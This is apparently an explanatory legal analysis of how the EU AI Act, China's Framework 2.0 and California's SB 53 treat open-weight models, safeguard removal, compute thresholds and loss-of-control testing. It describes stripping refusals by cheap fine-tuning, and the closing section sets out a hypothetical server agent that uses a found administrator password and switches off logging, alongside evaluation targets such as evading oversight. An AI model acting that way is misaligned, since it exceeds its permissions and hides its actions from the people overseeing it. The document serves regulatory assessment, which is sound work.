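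The Commission's February 2025 guidelines cover general-purpose systems, which have many lawful uses and some that Article 5 forbids. Under the guidelines, providers should not release a system that is "reasonably likely" to behave, or be used, in a banned way. According to *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025), by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the Commission expects providers to rule out the banned uses in their terms of use, build in safeguards, and act when they learn of misuse. Providers do not have to monitor all their users.

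Publishers of weights can meet only part of this. They can write terms, train the model to refuse, and correct the next version after someone reports misuse, but they cannot stop that person from using the old one. The guidelines allow for this limit to some extent, since responsibilities depend on who in the chain is best placed to prevent the harm. When a model runs on computers the publisher doesn't control, that will often be whoever builds an application on it, and the publisher is then responsible mostly for what it could have done before release.

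The guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has final authority to interpret Article 5. In early 2026, a year after the first bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum found that no authority had announced any enforcement of Article 5, so there is little practice to use as a guide.

### The ban on intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material

The newest bans on the list are the most relevant to open-weight models because they set out what a provider must do about misuse by others. According to the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Commission's proposal of November 2025 contained no such ban, and the Council and the European Parliament each added one during the negotiations. They acted after an outcry over Grok, the chatbot on the platform X, which for a time produced sexualised images of real people. *AI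 Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, accepted that the harms were real but called the bans rushed and objected that the legislators had bypassed the Act's procedure for revising Article 5.

Both bans have applied since 2 December 2026. The first covers systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. The person must consent to that particular generation or manipulation, so agreeing to pose for a photograph does not count as consent to being digitally undressed in it. The second covers child sexual abuse material as defined in a 2011 EU directive. It applies regardless of consent, even if the material is wholly synthetic.

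The first ban covers less than the phrase "sexualised deepfakes" suggests. In a recital, the legislators excluded cartoonish figures, images that show no identifiable person, and realistic pictures of partly undressed people whose intimate parts are not visible. According to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which cites Politico, the Grok images included a fake of Sweden's deputy prime minister in a bikini. A picture like that would ordinarily fall outside the ban, although it was part of the scandal that led to the ban. Editing an existing intimate picture also falls outside the ban if the edit does not expose more of the body or change the sexual activity shown.

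A provider can break either ban in two ways. The first is by supplying a system whose intended purpose is to make the forbidden material. Under the Act's definition, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter II*, an assessor establishes the intended purpose from what the provider has published, including instructions, advertising and technical documents. If a repository advertises a model as a tool for undressing people, that advertising is the evidence of its intended purpose.

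A provider can also breach the ban without any bad intention. An assessor has to establish both that the forbidden output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system that users can get without significant technical modification, and that the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The safeguards must reliably prevent the output, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and must correct misuse that someone observes or reports. A capable image model is not illegal merely because it could produce such pictures, and the legislators wrote that the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical capability.

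### What the ban demands of people who publish weights

The recitals list measures a provider could take: cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, detecting abuse, and handling complaints. The list covers both hosted and downloadable systems, but not all the measures remain effective after a model is downloaded. Data cleaning and refusal training shape the weights, so their effects are copied along with the weights. But a user can delete a filter in the accompanying code, and abuse detection on the developer's servers can't detect misuse of a copy running on someone else's.

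To be adequate, the measures must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or make it sufficiently unlikely. They must also allow for foreseeable attempts to get round them "without significant technical modification". A publisher whose only safeguard is a removable filter is in a weak position, because deleting a few lines of code is not a significant modification. Keeping sexual imagery out of the training data gives a much better defence, at least against users who run the model as published.

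Much then depends on what counts as a significant modification, which the regulation does not define. Retraining a model on a few hundred nude photographs is a real technical change, but it is also foreseeable, because hobbyists can do it at home and share the result. On a strict reading, publishers would have to make their weights resistant to such retraining, which developers do not know how to do reliably. That would come close to forbidding the release of capable image models. On a lenient reading, retraining is a significant modification, and the person who does it is responsible for the result. This fits better with the legislators' statement about technical capability, but it requires little of publishers, even for modifications they can easily predict. The Commission may settle this in its guidelines on the new bans. The draft is open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to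 The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

The duty to correct misuse is lighter for open releases. Corrective measures must be reasonable for the system, and one factor is its "release and distribution strategy (such as open-source releases)". A publisher could reasonably be expected to release a repaired version, withdraw the faulty one and ask sites hosting copies to do the same. Nothing in the text suggests that it must also retrieve copies people already have.

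The rule on consent is harder for publishers to satisfy. If a system is meant for making intimate images of real people who consent, the provider should distribute it in a way that makes it possible to reliably collect and prove that consent. A website can try to check, but someone who publishes weights for this purpose has no contact with the users or the people in their photographs, so it is hard to see how the release could comply.

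Testing for compliance carries a legal risk, because a tester who checks whether a model will produce child sexual abuse material may produce some. The regulation allows legitimate red-teaming only where national law provides a defence. A publisher should therefore establish what the law in its country allows before it runs the test.

A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. This applies whether the system lacked safeguards, the deployer bypassed them, or the system was lawful and meant for something else. A deployer who generates such an image by accident, or who does ordinary work with a badly protected model, does not break the ban.

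### How far the new bans are likely to be enforced

In the European Union, the AI Office supervises systems built on a general-purpose model if the same company or group developed both, as well as systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. If an unrelated developer builds an undressing service on a published open-weight model, the case will usually go to a national authority instead. National authorities are less prepared than the AI Office. UA.News reported that Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed theirs 15 months after the deadline, and that eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments.

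On the first day of the ban, people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular undressing websites, according to the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation. This is weak evidence of how the ban will work in a year, but a fair measure of how many operators left voluntarily. The Commission began with the distributors. It used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they were preventing the spread of such apps, The Brussels Times reported. Individuals can complain to the authorities or go to court.

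For tools built on open weights, acting against distributors is probably more promising than acting against operators. An operator who loses one website can set up another with the same copy of the model, but still needs a shop, a search engine or a payment service to reach customers and collect their money. This approach works less well against people who run the model on their own computers, because they need none of these services once they have the file.

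### What a licence adds

Some open-weight models are released under ordinary software licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, which allow any use provided that people who pass the model on keep the legal notices. DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model under the MIT licence, and OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0 with a short usage policy that requires users to obey the law. Someone who uses an MIT-licensed model to write malware commits a crime but does not breach the licence.

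Other developers restrict use through their licences. Meta's licences for its Llama models incorporate a policy that forbids, among other things, violence, weapons development and the sexual exploitation of children. The first versions of Stable Diffusion, an image model, came with an OpenRAIL licence, which lists forbidden uses and requires anyone who distributes a modified version to impose the same restrictions. Developers change licences between releases, so an assessor should read the one that came with the exact version used.

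It is unclear whether any developer has enforced one of these restrictions in court against someone who downloaded the weights. To do so, a developer would have to learn of a use on a private computer, identify the user and show that the terms bound that person. Terminating the licence does not disable the downloaded copy. The restrictions probably have most effect on the users least likely to misuse the model, because a company with assets and a reputation may well comply, while a criminal prepared to risk prison is unlikely to worry about a breach of contract.

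Licence terms do have some practical value. A website that hosts models can more readily remove a modified version if it plainly breaches the original licence. A publisher whose terms rule out banned uses has also done one of the things the Commission expects under its 2025 guidelines. A publisher that chooses the MIT licence without adding a separate policy has not, and should be able to point to other safeguards. Neither publisher's terms count for much as a technical safeguard under the new bans, because they don't make the model less likely to produce the picture.

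### "Malicious models" and the evidence on crime

China's Framework 2.0 warns about "malicious models", and so approaches misuse through the model rather than its use. The term is easy to apply to a model whose maker sells it for fraud. It is harder to apply to the many "uncensored" variants whose makers removed the refusals without saying why, since researchers, novelists and thieves may all download the same file. The EU's test of intended purpose gives an assessor documents to examine, but the Chinese text offers no equivalent.

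Framework 2.0 proposes stronger assessment of how flaws spread as the remedy, but this depends on the goodwill of whoever alters the model. Someone who retrains it to make it harmful has no reason to carry out the assessment and would not act on the result.

The amount of crime involving open-weight models is uncertain. RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), a September commentary from a British defence and security institute, concluded that most documented criminal activity had used closed models. It cited a Google report on a planned mass-hacking campaign using a previously unknown software flaw, which criminals had very probably used AI to find or exploit. Anthropic had documented growing use of models for malware and for stealing credentials and data. OpenAI had disrupted a scam network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for investment and romance fraud and to impersonate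 the police.

This is good evidence that criminals don't need open weights, and it counts against treating open release as the main source of AI-assisted crime. It is much weaker evidence that criminals rarely use open weights. Anthropic and OpenAI found misuse of their own services because they could see what customers were doing. Nobody can observe the use of a model on a private computer in the same way, so a count of documented cases would overrepresent closed models even if criminals used both kinds equally. The same bias applies to the case behind the new EU ban, since Grok published its images on a social network where everyone could see them.

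Despite this finding, RUSI argued that open-weight models are easier to misuse and are nearly as capable as the leading models, and that Britain should clarify how its investigatory powers apply to them before criminal use becomes routine. Investigators may have no company to ask for records. They would then have to find the evidence on a suspect's own devices, which usually means they must already have identified a suspect.

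### An image model altered to undress people

Suppose a company publishes an image-editing model under Apache 2.0, along with the code to run it and a demonstration page. Someone else retrains it on nude photographs and opens a website where visitors can upload a portrait and get back a realistic nude. Köver (2026) writes in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that such services ask visitors for only an email address and provide the first few pictures for free.

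The company has probably placed a system on the EU market, because it published working software as well as weights. Its intended purpose was ordinary photo editing, so the assessment depends on what the model could do before anyone modified it. The assessor should get the original version and ask it to undress a fictitious adult, several times and in several wordings, with any detachable filter switched off. If the model consistently complies, the company is likely to be in breach, even if its documentation is good. If the model fails because it never learned what to draw, and gained that knowledge only through the retraining, the company has a good defence on the lenient reading of "significant technical modification". In either case, the company has to respond to reports of misuse in a way that is reasonable for an open release.

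The website's operator is the easiest to classify. The service exists to make prohibited images and the operator runs it as a business, so offering free samples does not change the classification. Asking visitors to tick a box confirming they have permission is not a reliable way to obtain the consent of the person in the photograph. Altering someone else's model can also make the operator a provider with its own duties. The operator has not breached the licence, because Apache 2.0 permits the retraining. Under an OpenRAIL licence, the company might also have had a claim for breach.

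Article 5 plainly covers the website, but it is less certain to apply if the person who retrained the model has no website and uploads the new weights for free. Although the advertised purpose is the same, it is doubtful whether the upload is a commercial activity and whether a file of weights is a system. The host can still take the file down, and national criminal law may treat the uploader as an accomplice to what others do with it.

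The visitor's legal position depends on his purpose. An employee who makes such a picture for a gossip site is acting professionally, and his employer is a deployer that has used the system for a banned purpose. A man who makes a nude image from a colleague's photograph only for himself is outside the AI Act because his use is purely personal. The colleague may have a civil claim under national law, which the Act does not affect.

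Whether he has committed a crime depends on the country and on what he does next. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states, by June 2027, to criminalise creating sexually explicit fakes of a person without consent and then making them accessible to the public, where serious harm is likely. If he never shows the picture to anyone, the directive does not require member states to criminalise what he did, though stricter national law might. If the person in the photograph is a child, a 2011 EU directive generally makes producing the picture an offence, whether or not he shares it.

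## Classifying the model and finding who carries the duties

Anyone who engages in a practice banned by Article 5 of the EU AI Act is liable for it, whatever model they used. Most other duties depend on the class of the model or system and on which company counts as its provider. The EU, China and the US states each classify by a different measure, and none has a class for loss of control or for misuse of open weights. A company has to examine these two risks only if the rules already cover it under some other test, often the amount of computation used in training.

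### Systemic risk under the EU AI Act

The Act classifies models and systems separately. Its broader class of models is the general-purpose model. Many companies would struggle to judge whether a model can do enough distinct tasks to meet the Act's definition, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rough numerical test. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with one billion parameters, which is small by current standards, typically takes about that much computation. The definition takes precedence over the test, so a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose.

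A general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total is presumed to have such capabilities. The July 2026 amendments kept this threshold, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. They did not postpone any duty on general-purpose models, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*.

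A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Companies reserve computing capacity well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total they will use before the main training run begins. The notice may therefore be due before the model exists. Early notice is especially useful for an open-weight model, because the regulator can still ask questions while the developer has the only copy.

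The provider can argue that its model does not belong in the class, but it cannot use the model's safeguards as evidence. In the Commission's view, a model with safeguards still poses the risk, and the safeguards are part of how the provider manages it. An open-weight developer therefore cannot avoid the classification by showing that it trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. This seems right, since users can remove that training.

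A provider has a better chance if it can show that its model is well behind the leaders. The Commission's standard for "most advanced" rises as the leading models improve, so a model slightly above 10²⁵ FLOP has a stronger case in 2026 than it would have had three years earlier. A rising standard is poorly suited to misuse risk, because a model that can help someone write malware can still do so after better models appear. The Commission can limit this problem by designating such a model later.

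The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* lists the criteria in Annex XIII, which begin with the number of parameters, the training data and the computation. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also mentions the number of users, scalability and access to tools. Access to tools is directly relevant to loss of control because a model with a command line can do more damage than one that only produces text. The number of users is hard to establish for open-weight models because a download count does not show how many people run copies.

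Once a model is in this class, its provider has to assess both loss of control and misuse. The European Commission counts loss of control among the systemic risks, while the provider has to assess misuse under the Code of Practice's headings for types of harm.

OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face raised the question of whether these duties cover a model that its developer never meant to release. The Act exempts research and development before release, which favours OpenAI. But the European Commission also regards a model as being on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. The Commission also treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. If the research model came from the same run as a commercial model on the EU market, the same duties would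 apply to it. An assessor would have to ask OpenAI which run produced the research model.

### Why "high-risk" covers neither category

The Act's high-risk class applies to AI systems and depends on their purpose. The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can qualify. The first covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside conformity assessment. The second covers uses listed in Annex III, in fields such as biometrics, employment, education and migration.

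The list of high-risk uses includes neither loss of control nor misuse of open weights. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if its operators can stop it at any moment, while an agent that nobody could stop is usually not high-risk if it rewrites a retailer's software.

Misuse cannot make a system high-risk, because the classification depends on the provider's intended purpose and misuse is by definition outside that purpose. However, under the draft, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk if the provider's documents present it as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes it. A company that advertises an agent as able to do "any office job" could therefore make it high-risk, because office jobs include recruitment.

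This part of the Act requires providers to build human oversight into systems that are already high-risk. Arthur Cox, a law firm, explains that under the draft a human approver does not take a system out of the high-risk class, because the approver does not change what the system is for. Splitting the work among several agents does not take it out either, since the draft treats agents that together produce a high-risk decision as one system.

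According to Cuatrecasas, these rules will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The guidelines will not be binding even in their final form.

### China's five grades

According to the SESEC notice, Framework 2.0 has five risk levels: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. A system's level depends on its intelligence, its application and its scale of use. A capable model used in a harmless setting can therefore have a lower grade than a simpler one that helps to run a power grid.

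Of the three factors, the level of intelligence is the most closely related to loss of control, because a system that plans well can find more ways around its limits. It is an imperfect measure, since a highly intelligent model can do very little without tools. No factor concerns open weights. Scale doesn't cover them because nobody can measure the scale of an application when its copies run on private computers.

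The grades are also hard to reproduce. Neither SESEC nor Sheehan and Singer report numerical cut-offs or a formula for combining the factors, and Sheehan and Singer call the system "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic". Its drafters expected each sector's regulators to adapt it, so a hospital regulator and a bank regulator may legitimately grade the same model differently.

TC260 intended its standard *Cybersecurity Technology – Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Application* to supply the missing detail. It is unclear how far drafting has progressed since the call for participants in September 2025, so an assessor should check the standard's status before relying on it. Until TC260 publishes a final version, a grade depends on the assessor's judgement, so the assessor should record the reasons for each factor and the edition of the framework used.

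### Computation and revenue in US state law

The US state laws combine a compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's, with a revenue threshold of $500 million a year. Under California's SB 53, a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP is a "frontier developer" and must publish certain information about the model and report critical safety incidents. If the company and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" and must also publish and follow a safety framework.

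The revenue test spares small companies paperwork they might not be able to afford. It has little to do with danger, since a start-up's model can escape control or help a criminal as easily as a rich company's. Few companies could pay for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP without large revenue or rich investors, so the developers most likely to meet the compute test but not the revenue test are well-funded start-ups with few sales. Some of these release open weights.

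SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers a model that evades control and one that helps someone make a weapon, but neither behaviour affects which developers the statute covers. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP is outside the statute even if tests show that it does both.

| Scheme | What brings a model or system into scope | Loss of control | Misuse of open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation | A risk the provider must assess | Assessed by type of harm |
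| EU, high-risk | Intended use | Not a criterion, but human oversight is required | Outside the intended purpose |
| Framework 2.0 | Intelligence, application and scale | Partly reflected in level of intelligence | No factor |
| SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Part of catastrophic risk | Covered only through the harm it could cause |

### What the open-source exemption removes

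The AI Act's exemption for open-source systems does not cover banned practices. Under a separate exemption, providers of open-source general-purpose models do not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, prepare documentation for companies that build on the model or, if they are based outside the EU, appoint a representative there.

The provider's two remaining duties are to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission explains that releasing a model openly does not necessarily reveal what data went into it. The AI Office has begun to enforce the summary requirement. Mondaq reported that on 29 August 2026 the office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary and had not taken part in its informal compliance talks.

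To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences meet this condition. Licences limited to research or non-commercial use fail it, as do Meta's Llama licences, which require companies above a certain number of users to ask for separate permission. The developer also cannot charge for the model or make users buy support to get it.

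Licences that forbid harmful uses are harder to classify. In one paragraph of the guidelines, the Commission accepts only restrictions that ensure attribution and distribution on comparable terms. In another, it allows specific safety terms if they are proportionate and address a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. A short ban on weapons development would probably pass, but a long list like OpenRAIL's is more doubtful because every item would have to meet that test. A developer that adds use restrictions to discourage misuse therefore takes a small risk of losing the exemption.

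Legislators exempted open-source models from some of the paperwork because outsiders can examine the published weights and information themselves. The exemption ends when a model carries systemic risk, because publication does not show whether the developer tested the model for weapons knowledge or for attempts to avoid shutdown, and it makes any mistake harder to correct. The three exempted duties then apply again, so the authorities get the technical file and a foreign developer needs a representative in the EU. The extra duties on systemic-risk models also apply, since they never had an open-source exception. A provider regains the exemption if it persuades the Commission to take its model out of the systemic-risk class.

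### When a modifier becomes a provider

The AI Act does not settle when someone who modifies another company's general-purpose model becomes its provider. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

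Sometimes a modifier cannot be expected to know the original figure and cannot estimate it. The Commission then substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold:

- If the original model carries systemic risk, the line is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
- For any other general-purpose model, the line is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP.

A modifier that crosses the threshold and becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. If the original model carried systemic risk, the altered model is presumed to carry it too, and the modifier takes on all the duties for that class, including notifying the Commission.

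The rule applies only to parties other than the original developer. When the original developer retrains its model, the Commission regards the result as a later stage of the same model, so the developer's existing duties continue however small the change.

### Working out the numbers

For many large language models, the Commission accepts this estimate of training computation:

computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

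A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The model's training computation is above the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and below the American one of 10²⁶ FLOP. A third of that computation is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a modifier who uses more than that probably becomes a provider. A modifier who did not know the model's training computation and could not estimate it would be held to the stricter fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone altering a large model therefore benefits from finding out how much computation its developer used to train it.

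Now suppose someone fine-tunes the model on 10 million tokens, which is roughly the length of 80 novels:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10⁷ = 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

This is 500,000 times less than the one-third line and about 140,000 times less than the fallback. The guidelines also contain a formula based on hardware. With the processor speed and utilisation that the Commission assumes for Nvidia's H100 chip, the fine-tuning takes about 13.5 chip-hours, while reaching the one-third line would take nearly 7 million. The model does not fit on one chip, so the work would have to be spread over many, but it could be finished in an afternoon.

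A modification below the one-third threshold may be enough to remove a model's safeguards. Fine-tuning a model on examples of compliance with harmful requests can weaken its tendency to refuse them without teaching it anything new. People who make "abliterated" versions often edit the weights directly and may need almost no training. The one-third rule therefore lets someone turn a model that refuses to help with malware into one that helps, without taking on any of the duties of a model provider.

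An assessor who repeats the calculation should check the model's design first. The Commission's formula is for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token, whereas many large open-weight models use only a fraction of theirs. DeepSeek-V3, the basis of the R1 reasoning model, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Applying the formula to all the parameters gives 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the EU threshold, while counting only those used for each token gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴, well below it. The lower figure is the better estimate because it reflects the operations the computers performed.

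A provider must count the computation it used to generate non-public training data, including examples it later discarded. It may leave out the computation used to train a larger "parent" model whose abilities it then transferred to a smaller one, a method called distillation. A distilled model can therefore be more capable than one would expect from its figure. The Commission accepts estimates that are, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30 per cent. An error of that size would not change the result for either of these models.

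### Why the Commission chose a rule based on computation

The threshold uses computation mainly for convenience. A company can usually work out how much computation it used, but nobody has a simple, agreed measure of how much a model's capabilities have changed. The European Commission calls computation an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capability but considers it the most suitable measure for now. Training a larger model on the same data takes more computation, so the Commission made the threshold relative so that people who modify large models do not face a stricter rule than people who modify small ones.

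The Commission also wanted to protect small businesses. A Commission spokesperson, quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, said that many European companies modify existing models instead of developing their own, and should not be "unduly burdened" for a small change. For example, a shop that fine-tunes a model to answer questions about its stock has neither the means nor much reason to assess whether that model could help someone build a weapon.

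The rule is a sensible test of capability, because a modifier usually needs a lot of data and computation to give a model broad new abilities. But it doesn't work well for propensity, meaning how inclined a model is to use the abilities it has, because removing safeguards changes propensity and takes little computation. The Commission's own principle includes a significant change in systemic risk, so a modification can meet the principle while using far less computation than the threshold.

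It is open to argument whether the principle or the number prevails. *European commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a lawyers' commentary from Technology's Legal Edge, describes the test as case by case, with a presumption of significant change above one third of the original computation. That leaves room to treat someone who deliberately strips safeguards as a provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is less flexible, treating modifiers as providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original computation. An assessor would be unwise to rely on the case-by-case reading and expect enforcement against a small modifier, particularly as these guidelines are not binding either.

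The guidelines suggest that the original provider should deal with small modifications. One reason the Commission gives for placing duties on those who make large modifications is that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such changes will affect the risk. This implies that the provider can foresee the effect of smaller changes, and the removal of safeguards is among the most predictable changes to an open-weight model. The developer of a systemic-risk model should therefore cover the removal of safeguards in its risk assessment before release. This reasoning does not apply to a model without systemic risk, because its developer has no duty to make such an assessment. If someone then removes that model's safeguards, the Act's rules for general-purpose models do not require anyone to assess the result.

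Lowering the threshold would do little about this. A threshold of 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP would cover an enormous number of harmless adaptations, and people who strip safeguards for criminal purposes would ignore it. A rule about deliberately removing safeguards would be better targeted, but it would also cover researchers who remove them to study how models fail. The Commission says that few modifications may currently meet its criterion and that it may change its approach as the technology develops.

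### One agent under three systems

Suppose a US company publishes the 400-billion-parameter model under Apache 2.0. A hobbyist removes its refusals by fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens and offers the result as a free download. A Dutch software firm downloads the altered version, connects it to a command line and sells it as an agent that maintains customers' servers. A Polish logistics company buys the agent and gives it administrator passwords.

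In the EU, the original model is presumed to carry systemic risk, so the US company has the full set of duties despite the open licence. It must assess loss of control and the risks that would follow if someone removed the safeguards. The Commission treats the company that developed and uploaded the model as the provider, not the site that hosts the weights. The hobbyist is far below the one-third threshold and probably has no duties as a provider.

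The Dutch firm is the provider of the agent, which is an AI system. Maintaining a logistics company's servers is not ordinarily an Annex III use, so the agent is not high-risk as long as the firm describes it narrowly and consistently. The firm is then mainly subject to the ban on prohibited practices and the transparency rules, such as making sure people know they are dealing with an AI. The AI Office supervises the US company, and a national authority supervises the Dutch firm because it built on another company's model. If the firm thinks the US company has neglected its duties, it can complain to the AI Office.

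This division of duties is poorly suited to loss of control. The Dutch firm chose an altered model and gave it a command line, and the Polish company supplied the passwords. These choices largely determine how much damage the agent could do if it stopped following instructions, yet neither company has to assess loss of control as a systemic risk. The US company must assess it, but cannot know which tools and passwords its model will be given.

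Two small changes in the facts would change who carries the duties. If the US company had clearly excluded the EU from the model's distribution and use, the Dutch firm would probably count as the provider of the model as well as the agent, and so have systemic-risk duties for a model it did not train. Firms that build on open weights should therefore check the licence for such an exclusion. If the Polish company started using the agent to rank job applicants, it would change the agent's intended purpose to a high-risk one. Under the European Commission's explanation of Article 25, it would take on a provider's obligations once the high-risk rules apply.

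Under Framework 2.0, the agent's level of intelligence is high because it plans and acts by itself. The application is sensitive because administrator access lets the agent delete data or lock people out, and the scale is small. "Considerable" seems a fair grade. "Major" would be easier to defend if the firm had thousands of customers or the servers belonged to a hospital. The framework is less helpful in identifying who must act. Version 1.0 had separate guidelines for different kinds of participant, but SESEC notes that version 2.0 arranges them by stage of the life cycle, so an assessor has to work out who controls each stage. The guidelines are not binding on any of these participants.

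Nobody has duties under California's SB 53, because 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP is below the threshold. If the original training had used 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the US company would be a frontier developer, and a large frontier developer if its revenue exceeded $500 million. The other three would still be outside the statute, since none of them trained a model on that scale.

| Who | EU AI Act | Framework 2.0 (non-binding) | SB 53 |
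|---|---|---|---|
| US company, original developer | Provider of a systemic-risk model: notify, evaluate, mitigate, report, secure, document | Guidelines for development | None below 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Hobbyist, modifier | Probably none as a model provider | Guidelines for development, by analogy | None |
| Dutch firm, provider of the agent | No banned practices; transparency; high-risk duties if its materials include such uses | Guidelines for building and deploying the application | None |
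| Polish company, deployer | No banned practices; a provider's duties if it changes the purpose to a high-risk one | Guidelines for operation and use | None |

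## Testing an agent for loss of control

A provider that has signed the EU's Code of Practice must assess loss of control before it puts a systemic-risk model on the market. It must examine what the model can do, what it is inclined to do, and what its tools and permissions would let it do. Developers have plenty of practice measuring abilities but are much worse at measuring inclinations. OpenAI nevertheless shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026 because of its inclinations.

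### The steps the Code requires

The provider starts with its safety framework, which it must confirm at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, according to the text published by Future of Life Institute. During development, the provider runs quick tests at trigger points named in the framework, such as a certain amount of training computation or access to a new tool. It carries out the full assessment at least once before release, and again if something (for an agent, often a new tool) materially undermines the assessment's conclusions.

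The provider's first substantial task is to write scenarios that describe how loss of control could arise from this particular model. The Code lets the provider decide how many to write and how detailed to make them. For an agent that maintains customers' servers, a useful scenario might be that the agent runs into an access limit while clearing a backlog, uses an administrator's password that it finds in a file, and switches off the log that would have recorded this. Unlike "the model goes rogue", this scenario is specific enough for testers to know which abilities to look for and what counts as a failure.

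Next the provider collects evidence. Some of it is independent of the model and comes from incident databases, research literature and interviews with experts. The rest comes from evaluations of the model, which must be at least state of the art and must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Testers can use the Code's appendix as a checklist of capabilities, propensities and affordances that could lead to a systemic risk.

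| What to examine | Examples from the Code | Question about the server agent |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Long-horizon planning, evading human oversight, self-replication, knowing when it is being evaluated | Can it find the password, use it and hide the traces? |
| Propensities | Misalignment with human intent, disregard for legal duties, resistance to changes of goal, collusion with other AI systems | Does it do this when nobody has told it to? |
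| Affordances and context | Tools, computing power, degree of human oversight, ease of removing guardrails | Would it have enough access on a customer's network? |

The Code applies to models rather than to the products that other companies build on them. Under its recitals, the provider should still consider the software, such as a command line, and the computing power that people will foreseeably combine with the model.

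The provider uses the scenarios and the evidence to model how the harm could occur and to estimate its probability and severity. The estimate may be numerical, with a range of percentages for probability and a range of damage in euros, or verbal, such as "unlikely" and "high impact". Verbal estimates are probably more honest for loss of control at present, because there are few past cases to calculate a percentage from. But they also make it harder for an outsider to show that an estimate was wrong.

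The provider then places the model in a risk tier. A provider that has signed the Code can use other criteria for some risks, but it must use tiers for loss of control. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. The provider must define them by capabilities and may add propensities. It can therefore meet this requirement without limiting how often its model disobeys. This is a weakness in the Code, because two equally capable models can behave very differently.

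The provider must leave a safety margin when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The margin allows for later gains in capability, tests that missed some of what the model can do, and people bypassing safeguards. If the risk is too high, or soon will be, the provider must take measures such as withholding, restricting or recalling the model, and must add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The rule covers further development and use within the company as well as release.

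The provider puts all of this in a Model Report, which the AI Office should receive by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider can send the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it immediately sends an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. The report must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the Office can read what the model did instead of relying on a score.

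The report also has to state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. These conditions are a good place for a reviewer to start. For example, if a provider has written that its conclusion depends on a human approving every command, anyone can later check whether customers have turned off the approval step.

### Where developers set their thresholds

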